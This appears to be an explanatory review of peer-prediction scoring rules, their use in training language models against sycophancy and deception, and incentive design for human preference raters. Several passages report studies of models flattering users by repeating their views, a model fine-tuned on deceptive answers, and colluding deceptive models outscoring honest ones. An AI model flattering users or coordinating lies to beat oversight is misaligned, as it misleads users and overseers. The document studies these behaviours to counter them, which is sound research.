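Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less sycophantic. They prepared 1,000 true/false questions, each with a statement in which a user voices an opinion, and trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 800 of them. Training had three steps:

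1. The model writes 64 responses to a question and the user's statement. Each response contains an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true".
2. The truth serum scores each response, treating the 64 responses as the group of respondents.
3. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely, and those that score below it less likely.

Unlike the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, this reward doesn't require anyone to detect agreement or false beliefs.

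Peer-based scoring can favour an honest minority, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user wrongly believes a claim is true. Without the user's influence, the model would answer "false" 90% of the time, but 60% of samples repeat the user's view regardless of what they would otherwise have answered. "True" then gets 64% of the answers. Suppose also that samples that would have answered "true" on their own forecast that 93% of answers will be "true", and the others forecast 67%. Both forecasts are too high, so "false" is surprisingly common.

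| Reward | Score for answering "true" | Score for answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 1 | 0 |
| Truth serum, with forecasts that allow for sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Truth serum, with forecasts that ignore sycophancy | +1.12 | −0.67 |

The last row assumes forecasts of 82% and 18%, which would be sensible if no sample followed the user. The user's view is then more common than forecast, so the truth serum rewards sycophancy. The part of the score that rewards accurate forecasts should correct this over time. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore predicted that sycophancy would rise briefly before falling. They saw this in four of five runs that used truth-serum scores, though they ran each version only once.

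### Separating honest from sycophantic answers

The researchers prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one. Their proof treats each sample as a respondent with a private signal drawn from the model's own belief. It keeps Prelec's assumption that respondents start with the same beliefs, which is more plausible for copies of one model than for people. It also requires one sample's answer to be informative about the others.

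The most questionable assumption is that each response is either honest or sycophantic. A sycophantic response repeats the user's view regardless of its private signal, so if λ is the share of sycophantic responses,

share giving the user's view = λ + (1 − λ) × share who would honestly give that view

In support, Mytsyk and colleagues show responses in which the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the final answer states the opposite. But they also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that sycophancy changes a model's internal representations more deeply than a last-minute switch of answer would. If the user's statement changes the reasoning itself, the mistaken conclusion becomes part of the private signal and is rewarded as honest. Every training prompt included the user's statement, so the reward could not account for what the model would have answered without it.

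The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy. If all 64 samples give the user's view and forecast that everyone will, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A group that always reports the opposite of what it believes can score as high on its answers as an honest group. The researchers rely on the model starting out mostly honest.

### Results and rival rewards

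To measure sycophancy, Mytsyk and colleagues asked the model 100 new questions with and without the user's statement. Adding the statement changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points. They didn't ask the model for forecasts in this test.

The researchers then tried removing parts of the reward and replacing it with other rules.

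| Training reward | Change in answer flips (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Only the score for the answer | +24.5 | −29 |
| Only the score for the forecast | −13.6 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Randomised robust truth serum | +0.2 | −5 |
| Correctness, using known answers | −18.0 | +17 |

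Without the forecast score, the model collapsed onto a single answer, as the theory predicted it might. In the next row, the forecast score alone produced most of the improvement, which is harder to explain because that score doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers suggest that the prompt may have helped by mentioning a reward for surprisingly common answers, or that responses with better forecasts may also have tended to give honest answers. They tested neither explanation.

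The robust versions of the truth serum have stronger guarantees for small groups, but they didn't reduce sycophancy. The two rules that did, the full truth serum and the peer truth serum, give rarer answers a higher score. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this matters more than whether honesty is an equilibrium. A robust rule rewards matching a peer whatever the answer, so it doesn't penalise a group that drifts towards the user's view. But it also scores each response against only two others, and the extra noise could explain its failure. The result for forecasts alone also casts doubt on the conjecture, since that reward doesn't favour rare answers.

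The benefit didn't extend reliably to other models. On the same true/false test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size flipped slightly more often after training. Qwen had less room to improve, since it had flipped on only 10% of questions before training. Phi-3 improved by 9 points, but the researchers used the correct answers to choose which saved version to report. In a separate test with five rounds of user pressure, all five models held their position longer on average, three of them significantly.

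Training with the truth serum took about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on examples with known answers, because the model had to write 64 responses for every question. Fine-tuning on known answers cut flips to 1% and raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points. The truth serum therefore makes sense mainly when a developer has no trusted answers to train on.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

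Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compare answers from different models. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely a target model is to give the answer it gave. The expert makes this estimate once on its own and once after reading the answer of the model being scored, called the source:

score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

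The source scores +1.10 if reading its answer raises the estimate from 2% to 6%, and −0.69 if reading it lowers the estimate from 2% to 1%. Each model takes a turn as source and target, and its final score combines the results. The expert first sees earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how the two tend to relate. The answers include the reasoning, so models can earn credit for more than choosing the same option.

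The method can reward an informative answer even when it does not agree with other answers. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistake another person will make, so a correct answer can help the expert predict a wrong one.

To test peer-based scoring as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on quality scores from a judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model, which suggests that it mainly restored knowledge the model already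 had.

Peer prediction was most useful when the models being tested were much larger than the expert. Judges that scored answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare a weak expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and must rely on an informant. Because of that reliance, a misleading informant does more damage to the juror's predictions and earns a lower score.

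A stronger expert can make the method worse. The next table shows how closely scores correlated with correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because correctness is a yes-or-no measure. But the two negative values for peer prediction mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose an expert and find out in which subjects it works.

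Qiu and colleagues' proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires either that the models and experts share prior beliefs or that there are many models and experts with varied beliefs. It also assumes that models don't coordinate their lies. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant deceived, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two deceived, and results were mixed when three did.

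### Agreement between models that make the same mistakes

Models can agree on a wrong answer without any attempt to deceive. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, specialist knowledge and future events. They sampled each model 25 times and tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and the "surprisingly popular" rule. None of these methods was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

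The models' errors were strongly correlated. On mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. They even agreed more often than chance when the researchers showed them random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. These questions had no right answer, so shared knowledge can't explain that agreement.

The models also predicted other models' votes much better than they judged which answer was true. A model rewarded for agreement could therefore earn the reward by predicting other models' votes, without becoming more accurate.

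Mytsyk and colleagues cite this study as a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement, but surprisingly popular answers were unreliable in it too. On the 35 specialist questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models did far worse than chance on these questions, so many ways of reversing their answers would have scored well. Still, the surprisingly popular rule works only when a minority answers correctly and predicts that most others will answer differently, which seldom happened with these models.

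Many samples from one model are an even poorer substitute for many people. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question, a majority vote of 64 samples is still right 70% of the time. If 64 people were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Making the samples more random helps little. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

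Using different models helps if their errors differ enough. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across models was the best way to choose among 12 candidate answers without an answer key, on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

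### Recovering what a model already believes

Peer-based scoring works best when a model can give the right answer but gives another one. Mytsyk and colleagues' model could answer most questions correctly until a user pushed it towards an error, and Qiu and colleagues' damaged model had been more accurate before its deceptive training. Both models still gave some honest answers, so a scoring rule could make those answers more likely.

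The truth serum rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even when the belief is false. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", and that the same reward would preserve a model's error. They call their accuracy gains an empirical finding, not something the theory guarantees.

In the fluent-error example, payment rules and forecasts could identify the correct answer only because some raters had found the error. If language models replaced the raters and all of them missed the error, neither their votes nor their forecasts would reveal it. Sampling them more often wouldn't help, so someone would have to check the claim against a source.

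Agreement between models is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what is true. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, suggests treating agreement as a possible warning sign that a question needs evidence, tools or a human check. A developer who sent only disagreements to human reviewers would miss the errors that all the models share.

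## Checks, criteria and question wording

A developer who can get trusted answers for even some items doesn't have to pay raters for matching each other. In peer grading, for example, students mark each other's essays and a teaching assistant can re-mark a few. Reading an essay carefully takes effort. Glancing at its length, formatting and grammar takes almost none, and every student who does so sees much the same thing.

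### Paying for agreement with a trusted answer

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared two ways of paying raters when trusted answers are limited. Under both, the company checks a random share of items and pays raters for agreeing with the trusted answers on those. On the remaining items, it pays either by peer prediction or a flat amount. The researchers proved that, for a large class of peer-prediction rules, peer prediction needs at least as many checks as flat payment, even though it uses more information.

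Suppose a careful rater matches the trusted answer 90% of the time, and someone who just picks the more fluent answer matches it 60% of the time. Careful reading costs the equivalent of 6 cents per item, and a match on a checked item pays $1. If unchecked items pay a flat amount, careful reading raises pay only on checked items, by 30 cents on average. The lowest checking rate that makes the effort worthwhile is

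checking rate = cost of effort / (bonus × gain in accuracy) = 0.06 / (1 × 0.30) = 20%

The other raters' answers don't affect anyone's pay, so this rate is enough whatever they do.

Now suppose unchecked items pay $1 for matching another rater, and everyone picks the more fluent answer, so they always match. A rater who starts reading carefully gains 30 cents on checked items but matches the others on only 58% of unchecked ones, which costs 42 cents. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports contain nothing that raters had to work to find out. The company's checks now have to outweigh the reward for matching the group.

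| Pay for unchecked items | What the company wants to ensure | Lowest checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat amount | Careful work pays best, whatever others do | 20% |
| $1 for matching another rater | A careful group earns as much as one that follows fluency | 50% |
| $1 for matching another rater | One rater gains by leaving a group that follows fluency | 67% |

The proof applies whenever all raters would earn more by following the cue than by being honest if honest rating took no effort and the company checked nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) that this holds for every rule they knew of in the class they studied, though some need an extra condition on the scoring formula. The class covers rules that work with as few as three raters and don't require the company to know in advance how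 raters' findings are related. It includes Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but not Prelec's original truth serum, which needs a very large group.

### Objections to the proof

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue that the result depends on restrictive assumptions, one of which is that the bonus is fixed. In the example, raising the bonus from $1 to $4 would cut the necessary checking rate from 20% to 5%. The average bonus per item would still be 18 cents, but each rater's income would depend more on luck. Gao and colleagues also assume that pay adds up item by item, but a tournament that ranks raters can sometimes get more effort from the same budget.

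The third assumption is that raters who make no effort all see the same cue. Xu and colleagues point out that this guarantees the conclusion, because raters who agree perfectly on a cue that takes no effort to see then earn the maximum under peer prediction. In their simulations, with 50 raters making moderate effort, output agreement motivated raters better than checking 60% of items against known answers. But they programmed the simulated raters to report honestly, and lower effort only made the answers more random, so no rater could coordinate on fluency.

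Labelers judging chatbot answers could realistically share a cue. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort cues could still be a very strong criticism of peer prediction, and give the example of a labeler who finds it easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true. Their objection about the bonus is more useful to a developer, because it means that even a small number of trusted answers can motivate careful work if the stakes on each check are high enough.

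### When the trusted answer is the client's taste

Gao and colleagues allow the trusted evaluator to make mistakes but assume that the mistakes aren't biased in one direction. A client's reviewer may not meet that condition. Suppose the reviewer reads quickly and, when a fluent answer with an error (A) is paired with a correct answer (B), picks A 80% of the time. A rater who finds the error and votes for B then matches the reviewer 20% of the time, instead of the 80% they would get by voting for A, and loses 60 cents on average for each checked pair. Checking more pairs would increase the incentive to vote for A.

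Spot checks tie ratings to quality only if the trusted answers themselves reflect quality. If a trusted answer is just a reviewer's opinion, raters can pass by predicting that opinion. Prendergast's model has the same problem, because the employer has only an opinion to check against. A developer could therefore choose spot-check items that someone can settle with evidence, such as a calculation, a quotation or a program that either runs or fails. On questions of tone, where the client's preference is the standard, the rater's job is to match the client's reviewer.

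### Test questions for preference raters

Companies can also include test questions with trusted answers in raters' ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives two requirements for these questions. They need clear answers, since disagreement on a close call doesn't show carelessness, and they need to look like the other items, or raters will make an effort only on the test questions.

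To find suitable pairs at scale, the researchers used a reward model and kept the pairs on which it was most certain. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. The researchers then tested the method with 90 people on Prolific. Some test questions were real pairs chosen this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got every test question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than people who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the test questions were real pairs.

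The method could spread predicted approval, because the reward model learned what counts as right from earlier raters. In the fluent-error example, A gets 57.5% of the votes when raters vote honestly, so a reward model fitted to those votes has low confidence in A and the pair is unlikely to become a test question. If the checkers conform, A gets 86% and the model's confidence is much higher. If the company then selects the pair, a rater who reports the error fails the test. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the reward model's candidates, which would help if the experts check the claims. The experiment can't rule out this problem, because accuracy on a preference pair means matching a reference choice, and someone good at guessing the usual choice would do well on both the test questions and the rest.

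Adding more test questions also helps less than ordinary statistics suggests when raters get a bonus for passing a cutoff. A longer test measures their effort more precisely, but it also lets them relax until they are just above the cutoff. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this bonus with graduated pay, which rises steadily with the measured quality of the work. For each, they calculated how far the company's result falls short of what it could get if it observed quality perfectly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under graduated pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would divide the shortfall by about 2.4 under the bonus and by 4 under graduated pay.

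Liu and colleagues also argue that comparing raters with an expert works poorly when careful people legitimately differ. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer one answer to another, and the expert is a randomly chosen careful person. A careful rater would agree with the expert 52% of the time, and someone clicking at random would agree 50% of the time. That gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,500 checks. They propose checking whether raters agree with themselves instead. If careful raters always repeated their choice, 10 repeated pairs would usually be enough to expose random clicking, but would not expose a rater who always predicts the majority.

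### Scoring by criteria or comparing directly

A rubric lists criteria with points for each, which helps raters consider qualities they might otherwise overlook when weighing everything at once in a direct comparison. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by asking for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three answers in pairs.

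| Result | Rubrics | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ so much partly because the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task before ranking the three levels, which turns a small but consistent advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The rubrics did badly because their criteria rarely separated the levels. When answers from different levels were compared on a single criterion, they got the same points about three-quarters of the time.

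The better answers were also longer. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer. Returning lawyers then judged 300 matched comparisons. About 66% of direct comparison's advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps an excellent answer as much as brevity hurts it. If that share applied to all the comparisons, direct comparison's success rate without the length advantage would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%.

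Some of that length may have been a sign of quality, since a legal analysis that covers more exceptions takes more words. Length may have raised rubric scores too. But the lawyers may have been quicker at comparing partly because they used length, a cue every rater sees, as a shortcut. Direct comparison can therefore recover an intended ranking well even when raters rely heavily on public cues. A rubric would help with a fluent error only if it included a criterion for factual accuracy and raters had time to apply it.

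Another option is to score each answer separately. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data, with two students judging each pair. At one time they chose between the two answers, and at another they rated each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the other beside it. Agreement between the two students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate ratings, so comparisons weren't clearly more reliable.

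Ratings and direct choices also didn't measure quite the same thing. In 12% of cases, a student rated one answer higher but chose the other when asked to pick directly. The pairs that people disagreed about most differed between the two formats. Combining the two sets of labels didn't raise agreement, so collecting both isn't a simple way to get cleaner data.

In the comparison format, the students could say that neither answer was better, and they did so 20% of the time. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that human preference datasets seldom allow this. A rater with no view then has to choose on some other basis, and guessing what most people would pick is an obvious one. With a "no preference" option, these raters would not have to record a guess.

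### Inviting or discouraging personal judgment

The wording of a question can change how much people agree with each other, even when they aren't paid to agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
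|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria made no difference unless the criteria were detailed. People given only a short definition seem to have used their own judgment, much like the group asked for personal feelings. A developer who asks which answer is more "helpful" without saying more could therefore get a mixture of personal standards and, from raters who have a reason to guess, guesses about the company's standard.

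Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether a dataset should record a range of beliefs or apply a single one. In their experiment, raters in the third group agreed often because they had the same detailed instructions, without needing to predict each other's votes. The agreement rate alone wouldn't show whether raters were following shared instructions or conforming to each other, and it doesn't show that the guidelines are right. If the guidelines don't cover factual errors, raters could apply them perfectly and still choose a fluent answer that contains errors.

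*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters record which guideline they applied to each item, which would make such labels easier to audit. A reviewer could then find every pair that a rater judged on accuracy and check the claims. But the record is only the rater's account, and it may be wrong. People in Wu's choice-blindness experiment gave plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made.

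### Facts and verdicts

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that breaking a judgment into factual questions, which seems like a good way to keep approval out of it, produces answers that don't add up to the judgment people would have made. The researchers invented simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. An item broke a rule if it had at least one of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of workers said which features were present, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke the rule. Another group read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items per setting.

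The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The difference averaged under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the people who answered the factual questions what the features were for, such as judging whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, didn't remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations than people did.

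People may be more reluctant to call a dog "large" when that means it breaks a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a verdict is a holistic judgment and that developers should collect the kind of label they intend to use. For preference data, this means a company can't safely ask raters whether each answer contains an error and then treat every answer with an error as the worse one, since raters might forgive a trivial slip. But if the company needs to know whether a claim is true, the factual question is the right one, and it also gives raters less reason to think about what other people like.

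### Keeping other people's choices out of the label

Hiding other raters' labels stops raters from copying earlier choices, as participants did in the experiments by Hung and Plott and by Drehmann and colleagues. Raters who want to match the majority can still guess its vote from a response's length or fluency.

A company can also ask raters for their own view and, separately, for a forecast of other raters' votes, as the truth serum does, but set the pay for each question independently. If it paid raters for agreeing with others on the first question, they would have a reason to answer it with their forecast instead of their own view.

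Xu and colleagues describe a related design by Kong and Schoenebeck, which assumes that people who work harder also know what less careful people will notice. It pays the careful raters for correctly predicting the less careful ones' answers. Careful raters can then forecast the effect of the obvious cue separately and use their main report for what they found.

The two questions could also help a company decide where to use its trusted answers. In the fluent-error example, 28.5% of raters find the error and prefer B. If those raters all expect A to win, their replies mark the pair as worth checking. Gao and colleagues suggest that spot checks might be more efficient if the checking rate depended on raters' reports, though their proof assumes a fixed rate. The company would need to set pay carefully, because raters may avoid unusual answers if those answers bring unwelcome scrutiny. With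 the earlier figures, a check is worth 90 cents to a careful rater and 60 cents to one who follows fluency. If unchecked items paid a flat 75 cents, only the careful rater would want a check.

### Rules that don't require guessing about guesses

Another advantage of spot checks with flat pay is that raters don't have to think about each other. Such a rule gives each person what economists call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever other people do. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) defines a broader class of "strategically simple" rules, under which people can find their best choice from their beliefs about others' preferences and certainty that the others are rational. They never need to consider what other people believe about them.

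Börgers and Li's example is a sale with a price cap. The seller names a price up to the cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer needs no beliefs about the seller, and the seller needs only an estimate of what the buyer would pay. If both instead submit offers at the same time, the seller has to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller's, and so on. Output agreement creates the same endless chain of guesses, which is why level-k reasoning matters so much there.

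A peer-grading scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, might be a middle position. Trusted evaluators check the top layer of students, and students in each lower layer are rewarded based on how they compare with the layer above. With only two layers, a student in the lower one has to estimate what a careful reader would find, but doesn't need to guess how the upper layer expects other students to vote. This is only loosely comparable to Börgers and Li's definition, because their model concerns people's preferences, not facts that some people have noticed and others have missed.

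Even when honesty is the best strategy, thinking about other people can lead players away from it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested this with four language models in *Engineering Simplicity*. In one task, three bidders made sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth, whatever the others do. In the other, students ranked schools under a procedure that also makes honesty the best strategy. The researchers varied the text that accompanied the rules.

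| Text added to the prompt | Average error in bids | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Consider what other players will do | $3.16 → $3.93 | 4.2% → 5.1% |
| Consider what they expect you to do | $3.16 → $3.87 | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | $3.20 → $1.95 | 4.2% → 0.2% |

Prompts about other players made the models worse on average, while a short explanation of the rules made them better. The explanation for the auction was that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what they pay. The bidding results are less certain than they appear in the table. The increase for the second prompt wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the other two bidding effects weren't significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation.

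Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. More capable models, including GPT-5, already came within an average of 3 cents of the best bid, so they had little to gain from an explanation. The tasks didn't involve rating answers, and people may react differently from models. Still, the results give a company that uses spot checks a reason to tell raters plainly that other raters' choices won't affect their pay.

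### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks with flat pay otherwise | Trusted answers for a random share of items, and a large enough bonus | The trusted evaluator shares the raters' bias |
| Test questions | Clear answers, and pairs that look like ordinary work | A reward model trained on conforming votes supplies the answers |
| Self-consistency checks | Repeated pairs | Raters follow the same cue every time |
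| Rubrics | Criteria that capture the important differences, and more time | The criteria leave out what makes one answer better |
| Direct comparison | Two answers and a little time | Length or fluency decides the choice |
| Detailed guidelines | A settled standard and trained raters | The guidelines overlook something important, or the developer wants personal views |
| Questions about personal views | Raters who represent the relevant group | The question has a factual answer that few raters check |
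| Factual questions | Raters with the time and skill to check | The developer turns the facts into a verdict by a fixed rule |
| Hidden votes | Control over what raters see | Raters can predict the votes from a public cue |
| Separate view and forecast | Two questions, with separate pay for each | Nobody has found the error |

In the fluent-error example, hiding votes, no longer paying raters for agreement and asking for their personal views could at best restore honest voting, and B would still lose. Spot checks or factual questions could raise B's share further by giving raters a reason to check the claim. If 50% of raters checked it instead of 30%, and all raters reported honestly, B would win with 57.5% of the votes.
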